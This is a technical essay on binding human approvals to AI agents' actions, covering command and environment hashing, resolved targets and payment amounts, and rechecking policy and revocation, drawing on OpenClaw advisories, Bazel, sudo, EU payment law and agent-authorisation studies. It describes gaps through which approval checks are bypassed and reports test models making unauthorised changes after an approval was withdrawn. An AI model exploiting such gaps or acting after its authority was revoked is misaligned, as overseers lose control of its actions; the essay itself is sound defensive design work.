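OpenClaw can apply its one-script rule through launchers such as `npx` if they lead to a single local file. It refuses to create an approval for a package's named scripts, or for an ambiguous command involving several files, because it can't tell which file to bind. According to an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, OpenClaw used to recognise only a fixed list of ways to run a script, and for others it bound no file at all. Version 2026.3.11 extended the list and made OpenClaw refuse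 anything it can't bind.

This rule blocks many ordinary commands, including some that run a project's own build scripts. For these, OpenClaw recommends using a sandbox or a separate machine, or having the operator explicitly trust the whole workflow. The last option removes the per-run check, and people whose work the rule keeps interrupting may be tempted to choose it.

Even when it succeeds, the rule covers only one file. If `deploy.sh` loads a second script called `common.sh`, the binding protects only `deploy.sh`. A designer who knows the script can bind the digests of both files, but a general tool has no reliable way to find the second one, so OpenClaw describes its file binding as best-effort.

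### Environment variables: hash, select or clear

A program starts with a set of environment variables, usually inherited from whatever started it. Some variables, besides those in the billing example, can make a program load extra libraries or start a different helper program. Programs rarely declare which variables they read, so the designer has to decide how to handle them without a complete list.

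Hashing every environment variable catches any change to them, but it also blocks many harmless runs, even when each variable rarely changes. If forty variables each have an independent 2% chance of changing harmlessly before a run, the executor refuses about 55% of harmless runs.

Credentials are especially unsuitable for hashing because a service may replace an access token every hour without changing what the token permits. OpenClaw can supply a GitHub credential privately when each command starts, and later commands receive the refreshed token. A manifest for such a command should name the account and omit the token. Omitting the token also keeps a digest of the secret out of the approval log, where someone might use it to test guesses at a weak password.

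Hashing only selected variables causes far fewer refusals. With three variables at the same 2% rate, the executor would refuse about 6% of harmless runs. The danger is that the command may still inherit the other variables, which could then change without affecting the hash.

In OpenClaw, a command inherits the host's environment, and the agent can request additional or replacement values. OpenClaw binds the requested values but refuses some, including a new `PATH` and settings that would add libraries to a program. Agents often turn off git's page-by-page display by setting its pager to `cat` or to nothing. These settings are harmless, and OpenClaw normalises both to an empty value. If a command is wrapped in a shell string, then of the requested settings, OpenClaw keeps only those for the terminal, colours and language.

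A list of forbidden environment variables has to include every dangerous one, and it can never be finished because new programs bring new variables. OpenClaw's list has needed repeated additions. OSV describes one omission, which involved variables that configure git and the npm package manager. The fix blocked those names and whole families of similar ones. Rapid7, a security company, describes another omission, in versions before 2026.3.31, of variables that select a compiler.

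The other approach is to start with an empty environment and add only what the command needs. sudo, which lets a user run a command with another account's rights, works this way. According to the manual published by Arch Linux, sudo runs commands by default in "a new, minimal environment". It sets variables such as `HOME` and `USER` for the target account and copies others from the user's session only if its configuration permits them. Debian's manual describes the result as effectively a whitelist.

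According to Debian's *SUDOERS(5)*, sudo gives `PATH` and `TERM` default values if it doesn't preserve the user's own. An administrator can also fix the search path with `secure_path`, which Debian's *sudoers.5.md* lists among the settings that affect a command's environment.

sudo also inspects values. That manual, which belongs to sudo-rs, a newer version written in Rust, explains that the program removes any variable whose value begins with `()`, because the bash shell might treat it as a function. An administrator can turn off the original program's environment reset, but as Debian's *sudoers.5.man* notes, sudo-rs doesn't allow this.

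Clearing the environment before an approved command runs also keeps out variables that the designer has never heard of, so the designer doesn't need to know whether they matter. The hash needs to cover only the few values that the reviewer decides on.

### What happened when Bazel fixed `PATH`

Clearing the environment can break programs, and this has caused trouble for Bazel, a tool for building software. Bazel stores the result of each build step under a hash of the step's inputs and reuses the result when the hash recurs. If an irrelevant input changes the hash, Bazel repeats work it has already done, much as a spurious mismatch makes a reviewer repeat an approval. Bazel can also reuse the wrong result if the hash omits a relevant input, much as an approval check can miss a change.

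Bazel has traditionally passed the user's `PATH` to each step and included it in the hash. Jalloq (2022), in *Why does Bazel rebuild when switching terminals?*, describes a build that started from scratch in a different terminal, apparently because the code editor's built-in terminal had a different `PATH`. VirtusLab's *Hermeticity Settings* explains that two developers with different `PATH` values can't share results, even when their source code is identical.

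Bazel's remedy, the strict action environment, gives every step a fixed `PATH` instead of the user's. The developers made it the default in version 0.21, then reversed the change for the next version. Buchgraber (2019), in *Don't include PATH in the Action definition by default*, explained that it had hurt people who built software on their own machines. In the discussion that followed, Philipp Wollermann listed tools installed in unusual places, special compilers that needed their own search paths, and a Windows variable that Python used to identify the processor.

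The build for Gerrit, a code-review program, had the same problem. Gerrit's *bazel* explains that the build needed the program `node`, which Mac users couldn't install in either directory on the fixed path. *Add /usr/local/bin to default PATH under strict action env* records that Bazel later added a third directory.

Buchgraber proposed letting steps on the user's own machine inherit `PATH` but leaving it out of the hash used for shared results. Nicolas Lopez and Steven Bergsieker objected that Bazel might then reuse results made with different programs. Buchgraber replied that hashing `PATH` gave little protection against this, because you usually can't tell a tool's version from its name and location. Two machines can have the same `PATH` and different compilers. A hash that includes `PATH` can therefore change when someone adds a harmless directory, yet stay the same when someone replaces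 a program.

Andrew Suffield found that no single search path worked for every step. Shell scripts needed several directories to find ordinary tools, whereas a compiler he supplied needed an empty path so that it wouldn't pick up the system's. *Action environments*, a later discussion, similarly advises rule writers that a step using only self-contained tools shouldn't receive the user's variables, while one that runs tools configured by the user probably should. An executor can likewise keep a separate set of constants for each tool.

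Bazel made the strict environment the default again in version 9.0, according to its release notes. Bazel (2026) announced that version in January, seven years after the reversal. The designer of an approval system has a stronger reason than Bazel's to accept the early breakage, because a needless repeat takes up a person's attention rather than computing time. A build host also has far fewer tools than Bazel's users run, so it is easier to find a set of values that works.

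Most problems with a cleared environment appear the first time someone tests the tool, because the script can't find a program and stops. But if `deploy.sh` falls back to a default cluster when `DEPLOY_CLUSTER` is missing, clearing the variable sends the deployment to the wrong cluster without an error. The executor should therefore refuse to start if a required variable has no value. The manifest should also distinguish a missing variable from an empty one, since some programs treat them differently.

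A gentler method is to record a working environment once and reuse it. Bazel's *Specifying environment variables* (2016) proposed a command that would print the user's current variables in the format of Bazel's configuration file. An approval system could similarly store the environment at approval and run the command with that copy. The variables would then stay the same between approval and execution, but the copy would include any bad values already present and any secrets.

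Whichever method the designer chooses, the same code should build the environment for the hash and for the command. OSV's *OpenClaw* reports that OpenClaw's approval code once handled the names of some variables differently from the code that started commands, so the approval omitted variables that the command received. Version 2026.4.2 fixed this. Designers can prevent this kind of mismatch by building the set of variables once, hashing it and passing that same set to the program.

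### Libraries and configuration loaded at run time

A program may load dozens of files that its command never mentions, including shared libraries, Python packages, git settings and shell startup files. Any of them can change what the command does, as the git hook did. Most changes to these files are ordinary updates, which may happen daily on a developer's machine. Binding each file separately would produce a long manifest that rarely matched.

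The executor can turn off the extra loading in programs that allow it. With the `-I` option, Python ignores its own environment variables and the user's personal packages, and bash has options to skip its startup files. OpenClaw normally loads a saved copy of the user's shell shortcuts before running a command. It skips this copy when it rebuilds a reviewed command from a stored plan, so that a shortcut can't replace the approved program.

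Some commands explicitly load startup files by starting a login shell. OpenClaw can let a language model review low- and medium-risk commands, but it sends login-shell commands to a person because it doesn't bind the startup files. The person can't see those files in the request either, so changing the reviewer does little to supply the missing information.

If the program depends on libraries and configuration, the designer can package them with it in a container image, a read-only bundle of files from which the executor starts the program. One digest then covers all three. Any rebuild of the image changes the digest, so this works best when people rebuild it on a schedule rather than before every run.

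A similar effect is possible without containers. In the discussion that Buchgraber started, Théophane Hufschmitt described using nix-shell, which sets `PATH` to directories for exactly the packages that a project specifies. The available programs change only when `PATH` does, so Hufschmitt wanted Bazel to keep hashing it. Unlike on an ordinary machine, `PATH` is then a good summary of the installed software.

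If none of these is possible, the executor can leave the libraries out of the manifest and run the command on a machine where only trusted administrators can change them. Like identifying a protected program by its path, this relies on restricting who can change the files instead of hashing them.

### When a later request differs

Some systems receive the command again after approval and must handle any changes to it. For a command on a node, OpenClaw prepares a plan before the review and stores it with the approval. If the later request contains a different command or directory, OpenClaw uses the stored values instead. If the requested environment variables have changed, it rejects the run as a mismatch.

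Using the stored values avoids a spurious mismatch and ensures that the command the reviewer approved is the one that runs. However, the agent may not realise that its edit had no effect. If it changed `billing` to `invoices` after the approval, it would see a successful deployment and might report that it had updated the invoicing service. The result should therefore include the command that ran.

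A rejection reveals the mismatch immediately, which is useful if the change was an attack or a bug, but it also requires another approval when the change was trivial, such as a different `TERM`. Clearing the environment makes these extra approvals less frequent, because the executor doesn't accept trivial variables from the request.

### The command part of the billing manifest

The earlier list of five dependencies for the billing deployment assumed that its directory and shell stay the same. The manifest can ensure this by naming both:

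```
{ "program": "/bin/bash",
  "script": "/srv/deploy/deploy.sh",
  "script_sha256": "9f1c...",
  "options": { "service": "billing", "env": "prod" },
  "cwd": "/srv/deploy",
  "env": { "DEPLOY_CLUSTER": "prod-eu" },
  "executor_settings": 7 }
```

The last field is the version number of the executor's own settings, which include the fixed search path.

| Part of the command | In the hash | What the executor does |
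|---|---|---|
| Service and environment | named fields | builds the argument list in a fixed order |
| Working directory | full path | starts the script there |
| `/bin/bash` | path only, since the agent can't replace it | calls it by that path |
| `deploy.sh` | path and digest | copies the script, hashes the copy and runs it |
| `DEPLOY_CLUSTER` | exact value | sets it, and stops if it is missing |
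| `PATH` | version number of the settings | sets it to `/usr/bin:/bin` |
| `TERM` and `TMPDIR` | nothing | supplies any suitable value |
| Every other variable | nothing | removes it |

The hash still matches if the agent proposes the deployment again from another terminal, with its options in reverse order and a new temporary directory. It changes if the agent edits the script or selects another cluster. The hash does not yet cover the build's digest or the condition on the running version, both of which must be added.

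OpenClaw's existing bindings would cover much of this command, although reversing the options would require a new approval. They would also cover `DEPLOY_CLUSTER` if the agent included it in the request. But if the agent wrapped the command in `bash -c`, OpenClaw would drop that variable, because it keeps only display and language settings for such commands. The script would then use the host's value, if there was one. Changing the script to accept `--cluster prod-eu` as an option would avoid this problem and let the reviewer see the chosen cluster.

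## Targets, recipients and amounts

Binding `DEPLOY_CLUSTER` guarantees that `deploy.sh` receives the text `prod-eu`. But a configuration file maps `prod-eu` to the address of a particular cluster, and someone could edit that file while the approval is pending. Many actions have this gap because the request contains a name that another system resolves when the action runs.

### Names and what they lead to

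Resolving a name means looking up what it currently refers to. A mailing list resolves to its members, an image tag to the digest of one build, and a branch in a code repository to its latest commit. A customer's name resolves to an account number, and a symbolic link to the file it points to. Any of these results can change while the text of the request stays the same.

The simplest approach is to bind the name and resolve it when the action runs, which means the reviewer approves whatever the name points to at that moment. Trusted software can instead resolve the name before the review, put the result in the manifest and later act on that result without looking the name up again. A stricter system resolves the name before the review and again when the action runs, and refuses to run the action if the results differ, even if the approved target is still available.

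The right choice depends on what the reviewer means to approve. "Page the on-call engineer" means whoever is on duty when the message goes out. If the manifest contained a phone number instead, an alert approved in the evening could wake someone whose shift had ended. But approval to merge a branch covers the changes that the reviewer has read, so the manifest should contain the commit. Similarly, OpenClaw administrators can allow a program by its bare name or only at one location.

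Resolving a mailing list to its individual members can make approvals fail unnecessarily. Suppose a list of 200 employees gains or loses a member about once a week, at random times. If the manifest contains every member and the executor resolves the list again before sending, an approval that waits a day will fail about 13% of the time (1 − e^(−1/7) ≈ 0.13), and one that waits a week will fail about 63% of the time. For a notice about planned maintenance, all these refusals are spurious, because a new colleague should get the notice too, so binding the list's address is enough.

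A salary file for a mailing list of five people is different, since the reviewer would want to know about a sixth. The manifest should contain the five addresses, and the executor should send the file directly to them. If it sends the file to the list instead, the mail server looks up the members after the executor's check, and anyone who joined in between also gets the file.

Few reviewers will read 200 addresses. For a sensitive message to a large list, they can look at the number of members and any addresses outside the company. Just before sending, the executor checks the list and blocks the message if another outside address has joined, but not if a new employee has.

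For a merge, the manifest should identify the changes by their commit but the receiving branch by name, because the reviewer wants the changes in the current `main`. Binding the latest commit on `main` as well would rarely work on a busy project. If colleagues add twenty commits in an eight-hour day, an approval that waits an hour has about a 92% chance of failing. Binding the old content of only the files that the merge edits avoids most of these failures, but it misses changes elsewhere that break the new code, so the project's tests have to catch those.

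*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) takes the stricter approach. Its system, CXI, binds a set of edits to the commit they start from, the old and new content of each file, and the targets of any symbolic links. It rejects the same edits if they would apply to a different starting commit. In 400 test runs on code repositories, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised effects, and agents completed 231 of the tasks safely. In 73 of the other runs, the system couldn't parse the agent's output, and in 35 it authorised an action that didn't accomplish the task. In the remaining 61, it parsed the proposal but didn't authorise its effect, so at most 61 runs, or about 15%, were needless refusals.

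When `current` is a symbolic link, `rm current` deletes the link itself, while a program that writes to `current` normally changes the file the link points to. The manifest should therefore contain the link's own path for a deletion and the resolved path for a write. Someone could also redirect the link between the check and the write. To keep this from changing which file is written, the executor can open the file once, check which file it has opened, and write through that open file instead of following the link again.

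Binding both the name and the resolved identity makes sense when the action uses both, as in a bank transfer, where the payment order contains a name and an account number.

| Name in the request | What to bind | What the reviewer must see |
|---|---|---|
| Mailing list, for a routine notice | the list's address | the address and number of members |
| Mailing list, for a confidential file | each member's address | all the addresses, with outsiders marked |
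| Image tag | the build's digest | the version and what has changed since the one now running |
| Branch to merge | the commit | the changes |
| Branch that receives the merge | its name and the old content of the edited files | its name |
| Customer name, for a bank transfer | the name and the account number | both, and whether the bank's records agree |
| Symbolic link, for a write | the resolved path | the resolved path |

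### Values missing from the request

A tool's default is harder to write into the manifest when it isn't a constant. Suppose a refund tool refunds whatever remains of a payment when the call doesn't specify an amount. A reviewer who sees only `refund(payment=5512)` can't tell whether it will pay out £6 or £600, and the amount drops if a colleague refunds part of the payment before the call runs.

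Trusted software should therefore look up the amount before the review and write it into the manifest. The executor must then send that amount in the call. If the executor hashes £600 but sends the call without an amount, the payment service will use its current default. When a service doesn't accept an explicit value, the executor can at least look up the default just before acting and refuse to act if it has changed.

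CXI computes an action's effect with the defaults filled in. It also refuses a call unless its policy classifies every field that the tool accepts, so an update that adds a field will block the tool until someone classifies the field. That is inconvenient, but otherwise a new default could take effect unnoticed.

Credentials can determine a target too. Many online services work out the account, region or tenant (one customer's separate area within a shared service) from the access token sent with a call, so `delete_user("sam")` deletes a different Sam depending on the token. The arguments don't show which tenant the token selects, so the reviewer can't notice a wrong one, and the hash of the arguments is the same either way.

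The manifest should name the account, tenant and region, but copying them from a settings file isn't enough, because the file could pair a label such as `staging` with a production token. A tenant field in the request may not help either, because a service that relies on the token may ignore the field. The executor should ask the service which account the token belongs to, both before the review and before the action, and use the same token for the call. CXI's manifest includes the identity whose rights the call will use. For a database command, CXI also binds the database role and the structure of the tables.

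All of this has to happen before hashing. If the software fills in a default or a tenant afterwards, the reviewer hasn't seen it and the executor can't detect a change to it.

### The image and cluster for the billing deployment

`deploy.sh` needs a new option to install the billing build by its digest, because the current script reads the label itself. Trusted software looks up the digest before the review. The reviewer sees the version number and a list of changes since 4.1, both taken from the company's build records rather than from the agent, which could describe the build wrongly.

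An image label can lead to an index that lists one build for each type of processor. The manifest should contain the digest of the index, which covers all the builds. Resolving the label further, to the digest of the Intel build alone, would stop deployment of the same release to machines with ARM processors.

The manifest should contain both the cluster's name and an identifier that stays with the cluster. The reviewer recognises the name `prod-eu`, and the script uses it to find the cluster. The executor connects with the script's settings, confirms the cluster's identity and compares its identifier with the approved one. If someone has pointed `prod-eu` at another cluster, the deployment stops. The manifest should not list the cluster's individual machines, because the company may replace one on any day without affecting the decision.

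```
{ "program": "/bin/bash",
  "script": "/srv/deploy/deploy.sh",
  "script_sha256": "9f1c...",
  "options": { "service": "billing", "env": "prod",
               "image": "billing@sha256:41ab..." },
  "cwd": "/srv/deploy",
  "env": { "DEPLOY_CLUSTER": "prod-eu" },
  "cluster_id": "c-71f0",
  "executor_settings": 7 }
```

The executor's settings include the credential for deployments, so the settings' version number also covers the account the script uses. Only the condition on the running version is still missing.

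### What European payment law binds

European banks have had to bind approvals to specific payments for years. For most electronic payments, EU law requires them to confirm the payer's identity with at least two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint, which produces an authentication code. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 ties this code to the payment, a requirement it calls dynamic linking. The payer must see the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates it. The bank must also protect what the payer sees from tampering.

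A list of two fields works for payments because almost every payer cares about the same two things, the amount and the recipient. Shell commands have no equivalent pair of fields.

The regulation doesn't prescribe a method. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has said that the payer's own device doesn't have to compute the code. Some security devices have no letter keys, so the EBA was also asked whether the code could cover only the digits of an account number. It replied that the code could cover a meaningful part of the number, or none of it, as long as the system still met Article 5. An approval system can likewise control a value outside the hash. But software can hash a full account number as easily as part of one, so shortening it has no benefit.

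Article 5 also requires the code for a batch of payments to be specific to the total and to the payees. A code that covered only these would still match after someone swapped two payees' amounts, so a manifest for a batch should pair each payee with an amount.

Amounts that nobody knows in advance are harder to cover. The European Banking Federation raised the case of online groceries. The customer approves an estimate, but the final price depends on the weight of the goods and on substitutions, and staff may pack the order at four in the morning. The federation wanted the approval to cover a higher price if the customer had agreed that the price could vary and the increase was within reasonable expectations. It argued that a second approval would delay or lose orders without adding security, since the customer had already approved a genuine purchase.

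The EBA didn't accept this. If the parties know the amount in advance, the final amount must match the one the payer agreed to. If they don't, a card payment can go ahead at or below the agreed amount. For anything higher, the bank must authenticate the payer again or decline the payment. For example, if a customer approves €95 for groceries, a final bill of €88 goes through, but a bill of €97 requires new authentication.

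Shops can avoid repeat approvals by asking for a higher maximum, but the customer's bank may then block money on their account until it knows the final price. The *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) allows this for a card payment only if the customer has agreed to the exact sum to be blocked.

A new Payment Services Regulation would keep most of this. The Council of the EU's compromise text of April 2026 still ties authentication to a specific amount and payee for remote payments. It extends the rule on blocked money beyond cards and requires the blocked sum to be proportionate to what the payer can reasonably expect to pay. This limits how far a shop can raise the maximum to avoid asking for approval twice. The text also lets a payer authorise a series of transfers whose amounts vary under agreed conditions, which is a form of standing approval.

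The regulation is not yet law. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December and that most provisions are expected to apply from late 2028 or 2029. The Council's text requires the EBA to draft new technical standards for authentication, so the exact treatment of final amounts could still change.

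If a bank pays the account number that the payer gave, the law treats the payment as having reached the right payee, even if the payer meant someone else. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a check of the name against the account for euro transfers since October 2025, as The Paypers notes, and the new regulation would extend it to all credit transfers. The result alone doesn't entitle a bank to suspend a payment as suspected fraud, which seems sensible because names have many harmless variations. The account number determines where the money goes, but a reviewer should still see any name discrepancy before approving.

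Google's more recent Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is for purchases by AI agents. In the version announced in September 2025, a user who is present approves a purchase by signing a cart mandate, which covers the specific items and their price. For a delegated purchase, the user signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and a deadline. The agent can then buy something the user never saw, so software has to check the final cart against those conditions.

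### Working through a refund

Suppose the company has overcharged a customer, Anita Nair, by £60, and a support agent proposes to refund it. The manifest could be:

```
{ "tool": "refund",
  "from_account": "billing-uk-live",
  "payment": "pay_5512",
  "payee": "cust_8841",
  "to_account": "card_2f09",
  "amount": "60.00",
  "currency": "GBP",
  "memo": "Overcharge on invoice 5512",
  "idempotency_key": "refund-3107" }
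```

The manifest identifies the payee by customer number because two customers can share a name. The reviewer sees the customer's name next to the number. The manifest also needs the account that receives the money, because someone who has broken into the customer's profile could replace the card on it with their own after the approval, without changing the payee. If the payment service returns money only to the card that paid, the payment number already determines the destination, so the manifest can omit the account. The Council's text similarly exempts some refunds from strong customer authentication when the original payee sends the money back to the original payer. But that exemption concerns the payer's security, and the company still has its own reasons to check a refund.

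`from_account` is the company's own account, which the payment service would otherwise infer from the access token.

The amount has to match exactly. The European rule that accepts a lower final amount suits a shopper, who pays less, but a £45 refund instead of the approved £60 would leave this customer £15 short. Writing amounts with a fixed number of decimal places prevents `60` and `60.00` from producing different hashes.

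The hash should cover the currency as well as the amount, since €60 and £60 are different sums. If the customer paid in euros, the reviewer has to decide which currency to fix, because binding the amounts in both would cause a refusal whenever the exchange rate moved. The manifest can bind £60 and show the euro amount as an estimate. Similarly, under the Council's text, a payer who claims a refund because a payment was unexpectedly large can't blame exchange costs if the bank used the agreed reference rate.

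Whether to bind the memo depends on who or what reads it. If it appears on the customer's statement, the text should go in the manifest, because the reviewer may object to a careless phrase or a private detail. Santos-Grueiro would leave a field unprotected only if the receiving system demonstrably does nothing with it. A note that triggers an accounting program therefore needs protection, but an internal note that no program acts on can stay out of the manifest. To keep a bound memo's wording the same on every attempt, the executor can write it from a template that uses the invoice number.

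The request identifier needs more care here than in the billing deployment, where it was only a label in a log. Many payment services use an identifier called an idempotency key to recognise repeated requests and avoid paying twice. If the network fails after the service has paid and the agent retries with a new key, the customer may be paid twice and receive £120. If the hash covers the key, the new key causes a mismatch that blocks the retry. The executor should create one key for each approval and reuse it on every attempt. A separate identifier used only for the log can change between attempts.

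Even with the key in the manifest, a matching hash doesn't show whether the refund has already happened, because the manifest is the same the second time. CXI therefore marks an approval as used before it runs the action. Santos-Grueiro notes that this can't by itself guarantee a single payment, because the outside service also has to recognise duplicates.

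## Conditions that change between approval and execution

The refund manifest fully describes the payment to Anita Nair, but the company could still pay her twice. While the approval is pending, a colleague who takes her phone call may refund the same £60 under a separate approval with its own idempotency key, so the payment service will treat the two as different refunds. The reviewer assumed that nobody had returned the money yet, but the manifest doesn't record that assumption. The billing deployment has a similar gap, because its manifest doesn't yet record the version now running.

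Almost every action also requires that its approval still stands and is not too old, and that company policy still permits the action.

### Freezing a value or testing a condition

Binding a premise exactly freezes it at its value at approval. Rechecking it replaces that value with a condition, such as "lower than 4.2".

Let A be the set of values with which the reviewer would still approve the action, and let C be the set the executor accepts. Values in C but not in A cause missed changes, and values in A but not in C cause spurious mismatches. Freezing shrinks C to the single value at approval, so the executor catches every change in that value but also refuses everything else in A. A condition can bring C much closer to A if the designer knows roughly what A contains.

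A condition on the installed version is easy to get wrong. Suppose the approval requires the billing service to be at a version lower than 4.2, and `deploy.sh` converts the database whenever it upgrades from a version older than 4.0. If a colleague rolls the service back to 3.9 while the approval is pending, the condition still holds, and the approved deployment converts the production database. The condition should be "at least 4.0 and lower than 4.2". Requiring exactly 4.1 would also block the deployment after the rollback, even if nobody had anticipated one, but it would block it after a harmless update to 4.1.1 too.

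Freezing suits values that nobody can write a reliable rule for, such as a script's content. It also works well when the executor can act on the frozen value, such as a build's digest, instead of just comparing it.

A condition is better when a value often changes for good reasons and the decision depends on a limit or a status. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks an agent's calls against formal rules. For an online shop, the rules require an order to be pending before the agent cancels it and delivered before the agent arranges a return, whatever else about it has changed. Sankar and colleagues also replayed 1,390 runs in which agents worked without these checks. At least 33 calls had broken a rule and changed something, 14 of them because the current state didn't permit the action.

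### Record versions and If-Match

HTTP has a standard way to reject updates based on an outdated version of a record. The server gives each version a tag. A client that wants to change the record sends back the tag it last saw in the If-Match header, and the server makes the change only if that tag is still current. The server compares the tags and writes in one step, so the record can't change in between. If the refund manifest contained the payment record's tag, the second refund would fail because the colleague's refund would have changed the tag.

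The refund would also fail if someone corrected a spelling mistake in a note on the same record. This kind of check caused the sixteen refusals over an unread field in Santos-Grueiro's test. An agent can also cause the mismatch itself. In another test by Santos-Grueiro, all five models sent two writes together, both approved when a ticket was at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the protected service refused the second. If a reviewer approved two writes as a pair, the system should treat them as one action.

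Writes tied to a specific version of a record fail more often when the record is busy. Santos-Grueiro sent bursts of sixteen writes to a single record on cloud machines, all tied to the same version. One write in each burst succeeded and fifteen failed. Allowing more time didn't help, because the version the failed writes needed no longer existed.

A narrower check avoids most of these refusals. Sankar and colleagues hash only the state the authorisation depends on. For the refund, that is the amount already refunded for the overcharge, which the manifest can require to be zero. The executor can still use If-Match for the final step by reading the record, testing the condition, and sending the refund with the tag it has just read. That tag has to stay current for only a fraction of a second. If someone edits a note in that time, the executor can read the record and test again without going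 back to the reviewer.

If-Match also makes the opposite error. Suppose the reviewer withdraws the approval because the company has decided to take £60 off Anita Nair's next bill instead. The original payment hasn't changed, so the tag is still current and the refund goes through.

Santos-Grueiro tested this with approvals in one service and tickets in another. After a model prepared a change to a ticket, the test withdrew the approval without changing the ticket. Each combination in the table gave the same result in all fifteen runs.

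| Check | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn just after the check |
|---|---|---|
| If-Match on the ticket | change goes through | change goes through |
| Look up both services, then write | refused | change goes through |
| Check, then obtain and use a reservation | refused | refused |

### Whether the approval still stands

A reservation is a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. Just before the action, the approval service checks that the approval is still valid and issues the reservation. The service that holds the ticket then accepts the reservation and makes the change in a single step. If the approval and the ticket are in the same database, no reservation is needed, because one transaction can check the approval and write the change.

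In the last row of the table, the withdrawal came before the approval service had issued a reservation, so the service refused to issue one. A withdrawal made after the reservation is issued has no effect until the reservation expires. If a reservation lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the correct time, the change can happen up to τ + 2ε after issue.

A short lifetime limits this gap but can make valid actions fail. When Santos-Grueiro ran sixteen workers inside one client program, the median delay between receiving a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, and almost every reservation with a 100-millisecond lifetime expired before the worker used it. When each worker had its own process and its own record to change, about 96% of changes succeeded with a 100-millisecond lifetime and more than 99% with 300 milliseconds. The designer should measure the usual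 delay and set the lifetime a little above it.

OpenClaw accepts a similar gap for scheduled jobs. Once it has committed one use of a saved approval, the command may start even if someone revokes the approval at the same moment. OpenClaw still rechecks the policy immediately before starting the command.

Relying on the agent to notice a withdrawal isn't safe. Santos-Grueiro gave five models eighteen tasks and told them to make changes only while the approval and its conditions held. During each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Without a notice, four of the models each made an unauthorised change in 25 to 34 of 36 runs. The provider of the fifth, Claude Fable 5, refused many of the requests, but the model made an unauthorised change in 17 of the 22 runs it answered. When the system told the agents about the withdrawal or change, GPT-5.6 Sol made one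 unauthorised change and the two Claude models made none, but Gemma still made ten and Qwen fifteen.

Even a careful model can't react to a withdrawal of authority if it doesn't get another turn before the action runs. In LangChain, the model requests a change, the framework waits for approval, and the change runs when the framework resumes. Santos-Grueiro altered the conditions during that wait in 23 runs, and all 28 pending writes went ahead without authority.

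### Evidence from two different approvals

Checking the approval and the record separately can also fail when both are current. In a case Santos-Grueiro constructed, someone gives approval 3 for a change to a ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the same change at version 8 and later revokes it.

Approval 3 is still live but was for an older version of the ticket, and approval 4, which was for the current version 8, is no longer live. Suppose the executor looks separately for a live approval of the change and for evidence that someone approved it at version 8. It finds approval 3 in the first search and the version check from approval 4 in the second. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and current, so the executor makes the change, although no live approval covers the current version of the ticket.

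The remedy is to require a single approval to meet every condition. In Santos-Grueiro's design, each piece of evidence includes the identifier of the approval it belongs to, and the software compares these identifiers and rejects evidence from different approvals. Removing this comparison in a LangChain test let mixed evidence through. The identifiers must be unique, since reusing one would make evidence from two approvals look like evidence from one.

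An approval hash that covers the record's version already provides this link. Approval 3's hash covers version 7, so it can't match a manifest rebuilt with version 8. The problem can return when a designer replaces frozen values with live tests, because the executor might then read its conditions from the wrong place. The executor should read them from the manifest of the approval it is about to use.

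The same rule prevents some needless refusals. If two managers each approved the refund and one withdraws, the other's approval is enough if it meets every condition. An executor that stores only the first approval would refuse the refund if that approval were withdrawn. None of the seventeen advisories that Santos-Grueiro examined involves mixed evidence, so its frequency in practice is unknown.

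### Current policy

A company may change its rules while an approval is pending. It can put a hash of the whole policy in the manifest, so that any edit stops the action. Suppose a single policy file covers all the company's agents, and someone edits it at random times, about once every eight working hours. An approval that waits two hours would fail about 22% of the time (1 − e^(−2/8) ≈ 0.22). Most of these edits would concern other agents or commands, so most of the refusals would be unnecessary.

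OpenClaw instead checks whether the current policy still allows the command. Its Mac app makes this check just before the command starts, in the same locked transaction that records the decision. An edit to the policy can change its hash without stopping the command, as long as the command is still allowed. The command doesn't run if an administrator has withdrawn permission. It also doesn't run if the policy database is unavailable, because the copy of the policy on the user's screen is only for display.

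OpenClaw does require an unchanged hash when an administrator saves an edit to the policy. Any intervening edit matters here because someone working from an old copy could overwrite a colleague's changes. OpenClaw also keeps the record of a one-time approval separate from the policy, so using one approval doesn't count as a policy change that might hold up another command.

An advisory that Santos-Grueiro examined shows why the recheck is necessary. In OpenClaw, an action queued for a node still ran after an administrator had tightened the policy. The fix checks the policy when the gateway delivers the action, but the node runs it slightly later, which leaves a short gap in which the policy can change.

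The executor also has to check that the current policy allows the command with only the approval it has. The company might still allow production deployments but now require two approvers. If the executor checked only whether the policy allows the command, a deployment with one approval would pass.

### Shu's comparison of identifiers and meanings

It can be hard to define when an authorisation is still the same one. Shu (2026) encountered this problem while developing BSC-R, a check that resembles an approval hash, in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*. When the system authorises an action, BSC-R computes a keyed hash over the action, selected facts about the authorisation, and a single-use number. Just before the action takes effect, it compares these with the current facts. It also tests some conditions live, including whether anyone has revoked the authorisation.

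An early version of BSC-R required the authorisation record's internal identifier to stay the same. When the issuing software created a new record with identical rights, BSC-R refused the action because the identifier was different. Shu replaced the identifier with the facts that matter, such as who is acting, on whose authority, and within what scope. Leaving out too much would be just as bad, because the check might then accept one person's rights in place of another's. The final version still includes a digest of the policy, so a harmless policy edit would presumably stop an action that OpenClaw would allow.

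Shu tested the check on 10,302 actions that agents proposed in AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes agents to misleading instructions. After authorisation, a separate program changed the circumstances in all but 1,631 control cases. This left 4,403 cases invalid and 5,899 valid, so most of the valid cases involved a change that didn't invalidate them.

| What the system checks | Invalid actions that ran |
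|---|---|
| Authorisation at the start, with no later check | 4,403 (100%) |
| Whether the action is the same | 2,665 (60.5%) |
| Whether the authorisation facts are the same | 1,719 (39.0%) |
| Both | 0 |

All four versions let all 5,899 valid actions run. The percentages for the two partial checks add up to almost 100, which suggests that nearly every invalid case changed either the action or the facts, but not both. The percentages therefore reflect the mix of changes in the test and don't show that binding the facts matters more than binding the action.

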